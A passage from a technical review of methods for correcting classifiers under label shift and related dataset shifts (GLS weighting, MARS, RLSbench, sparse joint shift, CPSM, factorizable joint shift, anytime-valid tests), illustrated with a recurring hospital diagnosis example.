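The weights helped much more when the class frequencies differed, as the theory predicts. In another 100 tasks on digits, with various mismatches, IWDAN beat DANN every time and IWCDAN beat CDAN 94 times. On the mismatched digits, DANN reached 83.2% accuracy. Given the true class weights, it reached 94.4% when the researchers weighted only the comparison between domains, but 84.5% when they weighted only the training on labels. Most of the gain therefore came from no longer forcing the target to match the wrong mix of classes.

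A hospital without target labels could expect only lower accuracies than these from all the methods, because the researchers used target labels to choose when to stop training. For each run, they reported the highest accuracy reached on the target test images after any pass through the data. They did this for fairness to DANN, which gets worse with long training. This choice probably makes the gains over DANN look smaller than they would with a fixed stopping point.

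### Why wrong weights can persist

The weight estimate is valid only if GLS holds, but when training begins, the model has not yet learned a representation that satisfies GLS. Tachet des Combes and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees GLS at any point during training. They prove that if the source error is zero and some set of weights makes the source match the target, the quadratic program returns exactly those weights, even if they are wrong.

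Suppose a model makes no errors at the first hospital, where 20% of patients are ill, and the true prevalence at the second is 50%. The weights start at 1. If the encoder completely matches the distributions of the two hospitals' representations before the first weight update, the model classifies 20% of the second hospital's patients as ill. The program then estimates a prevalence of 20%, and the weights stay at 1. At least 30% of the second hospital's patients get the wrong diagnosis, but the training objective does not measure these errors.

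The weights can still improve if the update comes before the match is complete. Suppose the model still classifies 35% of target patients as ill. The program gives ill patients a weight of 0.35/0.20 = 1.75, and averaging this with the old weight gives 1.375. The weighted source then has a prevalence of 27.5%, which is closer to the truth. The paper proves that with no source error, the new estimate of a class's weight is at least as accurate as the current weight if the share of target cases the model assigns to that class lies between the class's currently weighted frequency and its true frequency. In the experiments, this condition held for most classes but not for all of them early in training.

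The loop both corrected and introduced errors on one of the mismatched digit tasks, from USPS to MNIST, where the digits 0 to 4 were under-represented in the source. DANN reached 86.7% accuracy, mistaking 26% of the target's 3s for 5s and 18% of its 4s for 9s. IWDAN corrected most of these errors and reached 94.4%, but it mistook 11% of the 7s for 9s, compared with 2% for DANN. It estimated a weight of 0.55 for 7s, when the true value was 0.70, and its weight for 9s was too high. Confusing the two digits distorts the weights, and under the distorted weights the source and target appear well matched despite the confusion.

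On the same task, class weights estimated from an unadapted model were slightly less accurate than weights that assume unchanged class frequencies. The overall distance from the true weights was 2.31 for the unadapted model and 2.16 with that assumption, compared with 1.15 for DANN and 0.38 for IWDAN.

Knowing the true class frequencies helps. On the mismatched Office-Home tasks, IWDAN reached 57.6% with estimated weights and 60.9% with the true ones. A hospital that knows its prevalence from a registry should supply it instead of estimating it during training. That removes the errors in the weights, but the encoder can still match the wrong classes, as it did with marker A.

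### Matching clusters by optimal transport

In *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift*, Rakotomamonjy, Flamary and colleagues (2021) object that the GLS weight estimate breaks down when p(z|y) still differs too much between source and target. Their alternative, MARS ("match and reweight strategy"), estimates class frequencies without assuming that p(z|y) is already the same. It sorts the target cases into as many clusters as there are classes, then pairs each source class with a different cluster so that the total distance is as small as possible. This is an optimal transport problem, in which one distribution is moved onto another over the smallest total distance. Each cluster's share of the target cases becomes the estimated frequency of its paired class. MARS then uses these estimates to weight the source and trains the encoder to match the weighted source to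 the target, as in the GLS loop.

Suppose scan readings average 2 in healthy patients and 6 in ill patients at the first hospital, with little overlap. The new scanner adds 3 to every reading, so the averages become 5 and 9. A model that classifies readings above 4 as positive now classifies nearly everyone as positive, and BBSE estimates a prevalence close to 100%. MARS finds one cluster around 5 and another around 9. Pairing 5 with 2 and 9 with 6 gives a total distance of 3 + 3 = 6, while the opposite pairing gives 1 + 7 = 8, so MARS assigns the clusters to the right classes. If 20% of patients are in the upper cluster, it correctly estimates a prevalence of 20%.

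The method works if the correct pairing is the closest one:

```
Σ_j d(source class j, target class j) ≤ Σ_j d(source class j, target class σ(j))   for every reordering σ
```

If the new scanner reversed the scale, so that the healthy averaged 6 and the ill averaged 2, MARS would pair each class with the wrong cluster and report 80% instead of 20%. Rakotomamonjy and colleagues say they have no way to check the condition after training, since that would require target labels.

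MARS also needs clusters that correspond to the classes. With the positive-or-negative test, the natural clusters are patients who test positive and patients who test negative. At the first hospital, where nothing has shifted, clustering the test results would give a prevalence of 32%, when the true figure is 20%. BBSE would give the correct 20% because it accounts for the test's known error rates.

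The experiments show this trade-off. On artificial data in which each class moved by a fixed amount, MARS did well over a wide range of class frequencies, while a version with GLS weights could not estimate the frequencies properly and failed. The results on images were less clear. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the per-class accuracies, and MARS uses hierarchical clustering.

| Task | No adaptation | GLS weights | MARS |
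|---|---|---|---|
| USPS to MNIST, balanced classes | 77.0% | 80.5% | 85.5% |
| USPS to MNIST, high imbalance | 78.5% | 71.5% | 77.1% |
| MNIST to USPS, high imbalance | 78.1% | 94.1% | 89.7% |
| MNIST to digits on photographic backgrounds, setting 1 | 58.3% | 63.1% | 56.6% |
| VisDA, setting 2 | 81.5% | 78.7% | 91.8% |
| VisDA, setting 3 | 78.4% | 78.0% | 73.9% |

MARS and GLS weights each had the higher average on seven of 14 digit and VisDA problems. Rakotomamonjy and colleagues report that MARS estimated the target's class frequencies better in 12 of 16 experiments and had the best average rank among the methods in their main comparison. A hospital could not tell from unlabelled scans which method suited its own case. In the last row, neither method did better than leaving the model unadapted.

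### A benchmark where classes and frequencies both change

Both papers introduced a method and tested it on a few image datasets. In a much larger study, *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) compared 13 existing methods, including the weighted versions of DANN and CDAN, on 14 datasets of images, text and tables. The classes in these datasets look somewhat different in source and target, for example because the data come from other hospitals or later years. Resampling the target to change its class frequencies by various amounts gave 560 pairs of source and target. They chose settings and stopping points using only held-out source data, as a hospital without target labels would have to.

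Adaptation often improved on ordinary training with source data when class frequencies changed little, but when the change was severe, nearly every adaptation method did worse than ordinary training on the image datasets. The weighted versions of DANN and CDAN did somewhat better than the unweighted ones but still often did worse than ordinary training.

The weights helped little on average. On at least 12 of the 14 datasets, they raised DANN's accuracy by no more than half a point. For tumour images from different hospitals, DANN raised accuracy from 77.0% to 86.7%, but the weighted version reached only 85.9%. On satellite images, DANN lowered accuracy from 69.0% to 60.1%, and adding weights raised it only to 60.3%. These averages include cases where class frequencies changed little or not at all, so the weights had little to correct. Even so, they are much weaker evidence for the weights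 than the gains of 6 to 9 points on the mismatched collections above.

Garg and colleagues got better results by combining two known corrections, which work with almost any adaptation method. Before each pass through the data, they resample the source so that every class is equally common, and do the same for the target using the model's predicted labels. Adaptation then compares similar mixes of classes. After training, they estimate the target's class frequencies with the regularized version of BBSE and apply prior adjustment to the model's output. The combination often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy to existing adaptation methods when class frequencies changed a lot, and changed accuracy by less than half a point when they stayed the same.

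For the text and tabular datasets, prior adjustment alone provided most of the benefit:

| Task | Ordinary training | Ordinary training with prior adjustment | CDAN with GLS weights | CDAN with both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission, later years | 57.6% | 59.0% | 56.7% | 59.9% |
| Income in three US states, later years | 77.4% | 80.0% | 78.4% | 80.4% |
| Toxic online comments, other articles | 86.8% | 89.1% | 87.2% | 88.9% |

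On these three tasks, no combination of methods beat ordinary training with prior adjustment by more than 0.9 points. A hospital working with patient records should therefore try prior adjustment before it trains a network to align representations. Adaptation helped more on images. FixMatch combined with both corrections was the best method overall, though no method was best on every dataset. FixMatch trains the model on its own confident predictions for altered copies of the target images.

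Both corrections rely on the model's predictions in the target, so they can fail in the same way as the GLS loop if the model confuses two classes there. They worked well in the benchmark because the classes had usually not changed enough to ruin those predictions. The benchmark's design may also favour prior adjustment, because Garg and colleagues changed the class frequencies by resampling, independently of how the classes look. An outbreak can change both how many patients are ill and how they present.

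Target labels would have helped even if used only to decide when to stop training. Stopping at the highest target accuracy instead of the highest source accuracy added about 2 points on images and about 8 on tabular data. The tabular gain was larger than any from adaptation or prior adjustment in the tabular rows above.

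## Sparse joint shift: labels and a few features change together

An outbreak can make illness much more common among older patients but leave younger ones unaffected. Prior adjustment cannot represent this change because it multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Input weighting cannot represent it either, because it assumes that p(y|x) is unchanged. Chen and colleagues proposed sparse joint shift (SJS) in 2022, which allows the labels and a few features to change together.

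Let x_I be the shifted features, such as age, and x_R the remaining ones. Given x_I and the label, x_R keeps its distribution:

```
p_t(x_R | x_I, y) = p_s(x_R | x_I, y)
```

This factor then cancels from the importance weight, which leaves

```
w(x, y) = p_t(x_I, y) / p_s(x_I, y)
```

If age is the only shifted feature, a hospital needs one weight per combination of age group and label, instead of one per label. Chen and colleagues give the example of a cancer model built in developed countries and used in a developing one, where patients are younger and cancer among the elderly may be more common.

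### A separate prevalence for each age group

Suppose half of the patients at each hospital are over 60. At the first hospital, 20% of each age group are ill, and the test is positive in 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy at any age. At the second, 68% of older patients and 32% of younger ones test positive, so the overall rate is 50%, as in the original example. If only age and illness have shifted, BBSE's two-class formula works within each age group:

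```
older patients:     (0.68 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.80
younger patients:   (0.32 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.20
```

The overall prevalence is 50%, and the formula also gives 50% when applied to all patients at once. Ordinary prior adjustment therefore uses the right prevalence but still gives every patient the wrong risk.

| Risk of illness | Older, positive | Older, negative | Younger, positive | Younger, negative |
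|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.059 | 0.50 | 0.059 |
| Prior adjustment for all patients together | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Prior adjustment within each age group | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.059 |

The bottom row is correct if SJS holds. But the test might instead have started to give more false positives in older patients. If the share of them who are ill stayed at 20%, a false positive rate of 65% would also make 68% of their tests positive. The true risks for older patients would then be 0.24 after a positive test and 0.125 after a negative one.

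| Correction | Excess Brier score if older patients are ill more often | Excess if the test gives more false positives in older patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Prior adjustment for all patients together | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Prior adjustment within each age group | 0 | 0.19 |

The more detailed correction attributes the whole increase in positive tests among older patients to illness in that group, so it performs best when its assumption holds and worst when the assumption does not.

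### Which shifts SJS includes

Label shift is the special case of sparse joint shift (SJS) with no shifted features. SJS also includes sparse covariate shift, in which the distribution of a few features changes but the distribution of the label and all other features given those few stays the same. For example, a hospital might admit more older patients, with everything else the same at each age.

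SJS does not cover covariate shift in general, because covariate shift can change the distribution of every feature. Allowing all the features to shift would cover it, but then no feature would stay fixed and the assumption would permit any change.

Some forms of SJS are neither label shift nor covariate shift. Chen and colleagues construct an example with two yes-or-no features, only one of which shifts. For cases with both features present, the probability of the label rises from 1/22 to 1/3 after the shift, which rules out covariate shift. The frequency of the shifted feature within one class rises from 10% to 50%, which rules out label shift. Generalized label shift would discard a feature like this one, whereas SJS keeps it and conditions on it.

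### When unlabelled inputs are enough

In the age example, we assumed that the hospital knew which feature had shifted. If it has to work this out from unlabelled data, the data may be consistent with two contradictory answers.

Suppose a hospital uses two tests, A and B, and half of its patients are ill. Each test is positive in 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, and their errors are independent, so the tests agree in 68% of patients. At another hospital, each test is still positive in half of the patients, but they agree in only 60%. If exactly one feature has shifted, one of the tests has probably become less accurate, but it could be either one.

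| Assumed change | Risk if A is positive and B negative | Risk if A is negative and B positive |
|---|---|---|
| Test A shifted with the label | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Test B shifted with the label | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Both explanations satisfy SJS with one shifted feature, and both fit the inputs exactly. A third test, C, with the same accuracy and independent errors would distinguish them, because it would agree with the unchanged test in 68% of patients, as before, but with the changed test in only 60%.

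Chen and colleagues prove a general condition for a unique answer. It involves the set of features that really shifted and any other set of the allowed size that someone might blame instead. The target distribution is identifiable if, once the values of all the features in both sets are fixed, the source distributions of the remaining features in each class are linearly independent, whatever those values are. This means that no class's distribution is a weighted sum of the others'. BBSE also requires linear independence, but of the confusion matrix. With two classes, the condition is that the remaining features are distributed differently among the ill and the healthy.

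This condition fails when too many features shift, because the true set and its rival can then together cover all the features, leaving none to tell the classes apart. Chen and colleagues say this happens when more than half of the features shift, but the example with two tests shows that the condition can already fail at exactly half. The leftover features must also take enough different values, since a single yes-or-no feature can separate two classes but not three.

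*Sparse Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2023) proves a similar result that is easier to check. An analyst can summarise the leftover features with a classifier's predictions, and the target is identifiable if the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible within every group. The groups are again the combinations of the features in both sets.

For two classes, he restates the condition as requiring that the leftover features add some information about the label. This is slightly too weak, because the features could add information in one group and none in another. If the hospital's test worked in older patients but was useless in younger ones, the restated condition would hold, yet nobody could tell from the test results how many younger patients were ill.

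### The SEES estimator

Chen and colleagues estimate the shift with a method called SEES, short for shift estimation and explanation under SJS. It looks for weights that make the labelled source cases resemble the unlabelled target cases:

```
minimise over w   distance between p_t(x) and Σ_y w(x, y) p_s(x, y)
subject to        w depends on the label and at most m features
```

The user chooses m. This procedure returns the true weights if the shift is identifiable, the true weights are among those considered, and both input distributions are known exactly.

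The continuous version, SEES-c, builds the weight from simple functions of the features, with separate coefficients for each label. Using the model's predicted probabilities for p_s(y|x), it maximises the average of

```
log Σ_y p_s(y|x) w(x, y)
```

over the target cases, and the weights must average 1 over the source. If the weight depended only on the label, this would be the likelihood that SLD maximises. A penalty pushes the coefficients of most features towards zero. The published formula adds the penalty to the quantity being maximised, which would encourage larger coefficients, so the sign should be negative.

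The simple functions limit which shifts SEES-c can represent. In the experiments, the weight was linear in each continuous feature, and its coefficients could not be negative. If age were a feature, the weight could rise with age but never fall, so SEES-c could not represent a shift toward younger patients unless the analyst added a function that decreases with age.

SEES-d is for discrete features, or continuous ones divided into ranges. It works as follows:

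1. Choose a candidate set of m features, such as age.
2. Count how often each combination of these features, some further features and the model's predicted label occurs in the source and in the target.
3. Use least squares to find the weights, one per label and combination of candidate features, that bring the source counts closest to the target counts.
4. Repeat for every other set of m features, and keep the set with the smallest remaining difference.

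SEES-d does not have to count every combination of inputs, because the predicted label summarizes what all the other features indicate about illness. Chen and colleagues prove that, with large enough samples, SEES-d identifies the shifted features with high probability under SJS if exactly m features shift, the weights are bounded and a form of the independence condition holds. The error in the weights then shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size.

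Both versions use the weights to estimate how a model's average loss changes between source and target:

```
estimated change = average over source cases of [w(x, y) − 1] × loss on the case
```

They do not retrain the model. Chen and colleagues leave open how to build models that are robust to different forms of SJS.

### The COVID-19 experiment

Chen and colleagues tested SEES on Israeli government records of people tested for COVID-19 in January 2022. The model used demographic details and symptoms to predict whether a person tested positive. In the source sample, the positive rate was 40% among both older and younger people. In the target sample, the researchers raised it to 80% among older people and 50% among younger people, but kept the number of people in each group the same.

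The model's accuracy differed by 15.5 percentage points between the two samples. The table shows how closely each method estimated this gap without target labels. KLIEP and DLU both estimate input weights, and DLU does so by training a classifier to predict whether an example comes from the source or the target.

| Method | Assumed shift | Mean squared error of the weights | Estimated gap in accuracy (true gap 15.5 points) |
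|---|---|---|---|
| SEES-d | SJS | 0.002 | 16.7 |
| SEES-c | SJS | 0.003 | 18.4 |
| BBSE | Label shift | 0.144 | 26.3 |
| KLIEP | Covariate shift | 0.573 | 1.58 |
| DLU | Covariate shift | 0.320 | 0.38 |

KLIEP's weights were less accurate than leaving every weight at 1, which would give a mean squared error of about 0.35. With age groups of equal size, the true weights are 2 for aged people who tested positive and 0.33 for those who tested negative, compared with 1.25 and 0.83 for young people. BBSE's weights depend only on the label, and even the best such weights would have an error of about 0.09, so better estimates of the class frequencies could have removed only about a third of BBSE's error.

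Comparing the two samples feature by feature would have pointed to the wrong cause, because the distributions of most features had changed but those of age and gender had not. Age had shifted only in its relationship to the label, which nobody could see without target labels. SEES-d still correctly identified age as a shifted feature.

The researchers also compared the methods on the same records under three types of shift. The table gives the square roots of their published squared errors, in percentage points of accuracy.

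| Shift | SEES-c | SEES-d | BBSE | KLIEP | DLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Covariate shift, by age | 3.2 | 3.9 | 17.9 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| SJS, by age | 1.7 | 4.4 | 11.6 | 13.9 | 15.8 |

Methods designed for one pure shift match or beat SEES under that shift but do much worse under the others. In a separate experiment, BBSE was slightly better than both versions of SEES under pure label shift. SEES therefore gives up little performance in exchange for protection against choosing the wrong type of shift. However, all three shifts in the table satisfy SJS, so the results do not show what happens when SJS is false.

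SEES-d's close estimate in the main experiment was also partly luck. When the researchers repeated the experiment 200 times with new random samples, SEES-d's estimated gap had a standard deviation of almost 6 points (a variance of 0.0033), compared with about 1.7 points for BBSE and about 0.4 for SEES-c. A hospital using SEES-d could check how much its estimates vary by drawing repeated random samples from its own data.

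In a test where three features had shifted with the label, SEES-d's error was nearly the same for any m from 2 to 5. It grew when m was much too small or too large.

### Real shifts between places and years

Chen and colleagues did not create the shifts in the real-world tests, so SJS may not have held. They trained models on US census data from one place or year to predict employment, income and health insurance, then used each method to estimate how a model's accuracy would change in another place or year. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) of these estimates in percentage points.

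| Task and model | SEES-c | SEES-d | BBSE | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment (EMPLOY), gradient boosting | 2.90 | 3.00 | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Income (INCOME), gradient boosting | 1.90 | 2.40 | 3.00 | 3.40 |
| Health insurance (INSURANCE), gradient boosting | 1.70 | 2.20 | 2.10 | 5.00 |
| Employment, neural network | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Income, neural network | 4.4 | 6.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| Health insurance, neural network | 2.2 | 4.7 | 10.8 | 7.3 |

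SEES-c had the smallest error in every row except one of the further tests with decision trees, where SEES-d was slightly better. BBSE was slightly more accurate than SEES-d on insurance with gradient boosting, with an error of 2.10 points against 2.20, and KLIEP was more accurate than SEES-d on employment with a neural network. The headline 66% reduction in error is for SEES-c relative to KLIEP on insurance. Relative to BBSE, the better of the two older methods there, the reduction is 19%.

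These results favour SEES-c for estimating accuracy, but the comparison doesn't include the baseline of assuming that accuracy has not changed, so it is unclear how much any of the methods gains over making no correction. An estimate of overall performance can also be accurate when the estimates for individual groups are wrong, because errors can cancel between groups, as they did for the overall prevalence in the age example.

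### Correcting an individual patient's risk

A hospital that wants corrected risks can use a formula from Tasche, which extends the rescaling formula of Saerens and colleagues to SJS:

```
p_t(y|x) = p_s(y|x) [p_t(y|x_I) / p_s(y|x_I)]  /  Σ_k p_s(k|x) [p_t(k|x_I) / p_s(k|x_I)]
```

The correction for sparse joint shift compares class frequencies only among patients with the same values of the shifted features. With two classes, it multiplies a patient's predicted odds of illness by the ratio of the new odds to the old odds in that patient's group.

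In the COVID-19 experiment, the positive rate among the aged rose from 40% to 80%, so their odds rose from 2/3 to 4, a factor of 6. Among the young, the odds rose from 2/3 to 1, a factor of 1.5. With equal age groups, the pooled rate rose from 40% to 65%, a factor of about 2.8. For two people to whom the original model gives a probability of 0.30, the formulas give:

| Correction | Aged person | Young person |
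|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Pooled prior adjustment | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Correction within age groups | 0.72 | 0.39 |

If doctors treated anyone with a probability above 50%, they would treat both people under pooled prior adjustment, but only the older one under the correction within age groups. The formula is exact, but its result is only as accurate as the group rates. In practice, those rates would come from SEES or a similar method, not from the experimenter.

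### The search for the shifted features

SEES reports the features it selects as an explanation of the shift. Tasche shows that this explanation is hard to justify, because if SJS holds for one set of features, it also holds for every larger set that contains it. For example, if labels shift together with age, SJS also holds for age and gender. Adding features therefore never worsens the fit, and including all of them always makes it perfect.

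A close fit to the target inputs is therefore weak evidence that a particular set of features has shifted. Tasche points out that covariate shift would also fit those inputs exactly. The penalty in SEES-c and the choice of m in SEES-d favour small sets, but this preference is an assumption that unlabelled data cannot confirm.

He suggests that an analyst with d features could consider only sets of d − 1, since larger sets inherit SJS from smaller ones. This reduces the number of candidates to d. The serious drawback is that any two different sets of d − 1 features together include all d features, so the theorems can no longer rule out a rival explanation. The example of tests A and B has this form, with d = 2, and the two candidate sets gave opposite risks.

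Tasche also finds an inconsistency in SEES-d. For different candidate sets, SEES-d compares source and target on different combinations of features, so the differences it minimises are not on a common scale. This does no harm if SJS holds exactly and the samples are very large, because the true set then leaves no difference. But real data satisfy SJS only approximately, so SEES-d could choose a set because it was tested on combinations that were easier to match. A fairer search would use the same combinations for every set, although this would take more computing.

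A hospital with a medical reason to suspect particular features can avoid the search. If staff know that an infection mainly affects older people, they can specify age in advance and check whether the illness rate at each age looks plausible.

### When SJS and covariate shift stand or fall together

Unlabelled data can sometimes show that the choice between SJS and covariate shift doesn't matter. Tasche considers cases where the remaining features keep their distribution given the shifted ones:

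```
p_t(x_R | x_I) = p_s(x_R | x_I)
```

This equation contains no labels, so a hospital can check it. In the age example, it would mean that within each age group, the same share of patients tests positive at both hospitals. He proves that if the equation holds and the remaining features distinguish the classes within every group, SJS and covariate shift are either both true or both false.

In the hospital example, an age group's positive rate under SJS is 0.20 plus 0.60 times its prevalence. If the positive rate doesn't change, neither does the prevalence, so the risk for each age and test result stays the same, which is covariate shift.

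Both assumptions can still be false. Prevalence in each age group might fall from 20% to 10% while the false positive rate rises from 20% to about 27%. The share of positive tests would stay at 32%, but the risk after a positive test would fall from 0.50 to 0.25. Tasche therefore suggests only that someone willing to assume either SJS or covariate shift might then prefer covariate shift, because it is easier to handle. Under covariate shift, a model that is accurate at every input needs no correction.

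If every class is possible at every input and the equation fails, SJS for those features and covariate shift cannot both be true. The equation fails in the age example, where the positive rate among older patients rose from 32% to 68%. Prevalence in this group would be 36% under covariate shift and 80% under SJS. The hospital must therefore choose between the two assumptions, but it cannot decide which from the inputs alone.

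Tasche also gives a numerical example in which both are supposed to hold, but it contains a slip. For cases without the first feature, the probability of the label rises from 0.4 to 0.6 when it should stay at 0.4. Both do hold when the share of older patients changes and everything else stays the same at each age.

### Conditional probability shift

Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, concentrate on the part of SJS that changes predictions. Let z be the features that may shift and y the label. Their joint distribution can change through p(z), p(y|z), or both. It follows from the correction formula that a change in p(z) alone leaves every patient's risk the same. They therefore define conditional probability shift (CPS) as a change in p(y|z) while the distribution of the other features given z and y stays the same.

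In their example, a disease affects 20% of people aged 40 or under and 40% of older people in the source population. In the target population, the rates are 10% and 50%. If the age groups are the same size, overall prevalence is 30% in both populations, so prior adjustment leaves the predictions unchanged. But a predicted risk of 0.30 should become 0.16 for someone aged 40 or under and 0.39 for someone older.

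Their method, CPSM, asks the user to choose z. It first fits a model of p(y|z) and a classifier for p(y|x, z) to the source data. It then alternates two steps on the unlabelled target cases:

1. Use the correction formula and the current estimate of the target's p(y|z) to rescale each case's probability.
2. Fit a logistic regression of these rescaled probabilities on z, which gives the next estimate of p(y|z).

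If z is empty, this procedure is SLD. If z is an age group, it amounts to running SLD separately in each group. At the second hospital, the estimated prevalence rises from 20% to 36%, 51%, 61% and so on towards 80% for the older patients, and stays at 20% for the younger ones.

Teisseyre and Mielniczuk prove that no round makes the observed inputs less probable, but this does not guarantee a unique or correct answer. CPSM places no limit on the number of features in z, but if z includes nearly everything informative about the label, too little is left to estimate p(y|z). Choosing z in advance removes one source of ambiguity. Because the method does not have to consider other sets of shifted features, the remaining features need to separate the classes only within the groups defined by z.

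CPSM was tested on artificial data and on records of 33,166 intensive care patients from the MIMIC database. In the artificial data, it had a clear advantage when p(y|z) changed, even if overall prevalence stayed the same. The artificial data was designed to satisfy both the CPS assumption and the logistic form of p(y|z).

For the medical records, they sampled patients so that a disease was equally common above and below age 60 in the source but more common above 60 in the target. The table shows balanced accuracy for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, with logistic regression as the classifier and age as z.

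| Share ill in the source, at all ages | Share ill over 60 in the target | No correction | SLD | SEES | CPSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 51.0% | 56.7% | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| 5% | 75% | 50.8% | 62.6% | 60.8% | 79.6% |
| 10% | 80% | 52.4% | 63.5% | 77.4% | 84.2% |
| 20% | 70% | 57.3% | 62.7% | 78.4% | 74.3% |
| 20% | 90% | 58.2% | 64.1% | 85.5% | 84.5% |

CPSM did best when the disease was rare in the source, and SEES usually did best when it was more common. With neural networks, SEES usually had slightly higher balanced accuracy, but in most cases CPSM's probabilities were closer to those of a model trained on target labels. CPSM was also faster. With logistic regression, it took 91 seconds and SEES took 429.

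CPSM had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers gave it age as the shifted feature, whereas SEES is designed to find the shifted feature itself. They also created the shift by sampling only on age and disease, so the distribution of the other features given age and disease did not change. The disease became more common overall in every test, so none of them covered the case that most distinguishes CPS from label shift, in which overall prevalence stays the same.

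SLD's gain over no correction must come from the cut-off for classifying patients as ill. The researchers classified a patient as ill if the corrected risk exceeded the estimated prevalence. Prior adjustment multiplies the patient's odds and the prevalence odds by the same number, so SLD classifies patients exactly as the original model would with the source prevalence as its cut-off. CPSM can achieve more because it raises the risks of older patients relative to those of younger ones.

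Teisseyre and Mielniczuk leave several practical questions for later work, including how to choose z from data and how well the method tolerates small violations of its assumption. The age example suggests that large violations can be harmful, since in that example CPSM would produce the same risks as prior adjustment within each age group.

### Factorizable joint shift

Factorizable joint shift (FJS), the combination of a label shift and a covariate shift introduced at the start, allows every feature to change its distribution but restricts how the risks can change. For two classes, this restriction is simple. The importance weight has the form

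```
p_t(x, y) / p_s(x, y) = h(x) g(y)
```

so h(x) cancels when we compare the two labels at the same inputs, and

```
target odds of illness at x = c × source odds of illness at x,   where c = g(ill) / g(healthy)
```

Under FJS, every patient's odds of disease change by the same factor c, which can be any positive number. Under label shift, c is the change in the prevalence odds, and under covariate shift it is 1. FJS cannot represent a disease that becomes more common only among older patients, but SJS can. However, SJS cannot represent a covariate shift that affects every feature unless all its restrictions are removed.

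| Model | What stays fixed | Whether unlabelled target inputs determine the shift |
|---|---|---|
| SJS with unknown shifted features | The remaining features' distribution given the shifted features and the label | Yes, if the features outside the true set and any rival set still separate the classes in every group |
| CPS with chosen features z | The remaining features' distribution given z and the label | Yes, if the remaining features separate the classes in every group defined by z |
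| FJS | For two classes, the ratio between the classes' input distributions, up to a constant factor | No, unless there is a further constraint |

In *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, Tasche extends the analysis from classes to numerical labels, such as blood pressure. He repeats his earlier finding that unlabelled inputs alone do not determine the shift under FJS. The original hospital example, with a single test and 50% positive results, shows how much remains open:

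| Factor c | Risk after a positive test | Risk after a negative test | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.030 | 18% |
| 1 (covariate shift) | 0.50 | 0.059 | 28% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 39% |
| 4 (label shift) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 72% |

All five rows fit the inputs perfectly, so assuming only FJS gives no basis for choosing among them. Tasche also considers the case where the target's inputs and label frequencies are both known. Suppose a registry reports that 35% of the second hospital's patients are ill. Ordinary prior adjustment would multiply the odds by 2.15 and predict risks of 0.68 and 0.12, which average 40% instead of the reported 35%. Under FJS, the only factor consistent with both the registry and the test results is about 1.57, which gives risks of 0.61 and 0.089. Without the FJS assumption, any two risks that average 35% would fit just as well.

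## Checking a correction against labelled target cases

The unlabelled test results at the second hospital are consistent with an unchanged risk, a fourfold rise in every patient's odds of illness, or anything in between. Once the hospital has diagnosed some of its patients, it can judge a correction by how well the corrected predictions match those diagnoses, even without knowing which type of shift occurred.

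The hospital should compare the corrected model with the uncorrected one, which it can always keep using. It should finalize both sets of predictions before looking at any diagnoses, then score them on the same randomly chosen patients. If it adjusts the correction after seeing the diagnoses, it partly fits the correction to those patients, and the score will overstate how well the correction works.

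Scoring both versions on the same patients also reduces the number of labels needed. If the shift is label shift, prior adjustment lowers the average Brier score in the running example by 0.055. With this paired design, about 125 diagnosed patients give a 90% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% level. If the hospital scored each version on a separate group, it would need about 420 diagnosed patients in each group.

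### A total that the hospital can check after every diagnosis

The figure of 125 assumes that the hospital chooses the sample size in advance and tests once. If it tests after every diagnosis and stops at the first significant result, its false alarm rate will exceed 5%. In *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, Choi (2026) presents a test for prior adjustment that allows continual checking. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (Choi, 2026) extends the test to any correction fixed in advance.

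The test keeps a running total that starts at 1. Each diagnosed patient multiplies it by

```
corrected probability of the patient's outcome / uncorrected probability of that outcome
```

In the running example, prior adjustment changes the risk from 0.50 to 0.80 after a positive test and from 0.059 to 0.20 after a negative one. There are therefore four possible factors:

| | Patient is ill | Patient is healthy |
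|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 0.80/0.50 = 1.6 | 0.20/0.50 = 0.4 |
| Negative test | 0.20/0.059 = 3.4 | 0.80/0.941 = 0.85 |

If the uncorrected model is right, the factors average 1 after either result:

```
positive test:   0.50 × 1.6 + 0.50 × 0.4 = 1
negative test:   0.059 × 3.4 + 0.941 × 0.85 = 1
```

The total then behaves like the money of someone who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever exceeds 20 is at most 1 in 20. A hospital that accepts the correction when the total exceeds 20 therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, no matter how often it checks the total.

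Suppose the true shift is label shift and 20 patients have exactly the expected mix of results: 8 positive and ill, 2 positive and healthy, 2 negative and ill, and 8 negative and healthy. The total is 1.6⁸ × 0.4² × 3.4² × 0.85⁸ = 21.6, just enough to pass. The natural logarithm of the total is the corrected model's accumulated advantage in log score. The average change in this advantage per patient depends on the true shift.

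| True shift | Average change in the log of the total, per patient | Typical course |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | +0.154 | Passes 20 after about 20 patients |
| Covariate shift | −0.152 | Falls below 0.05 after about 20 patients |
| Mixed shift | −0.291 | Falls below 0.05 after about 10 patients |

Individual runs vary a lot. Under label shift, the hospital would need roughly 40 patients for a 90% chance of passing.

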